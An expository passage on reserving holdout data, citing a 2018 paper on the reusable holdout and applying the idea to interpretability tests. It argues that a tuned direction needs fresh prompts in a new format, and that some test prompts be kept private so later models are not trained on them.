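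*The Generic Holdout* (2018) says that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the reserved set. It proposes instead that scientists explore freely on one set of data and use the reserved set to confirm hypotheses before publication.

Interpretability researchers can also write new prompts, which is much cheaper than drilling a new well. But testing on 200 more worksheets from the same template would guard only against fitting the first 200 too closely. If the researcher has adjusted the direction until it no longer responds to lettered options, the next test needs a different layout, such as a form with blanks to fill in. Publishing the prompts helps others repeat the test, but developers may then train later models on them, so some prompts should stay private.
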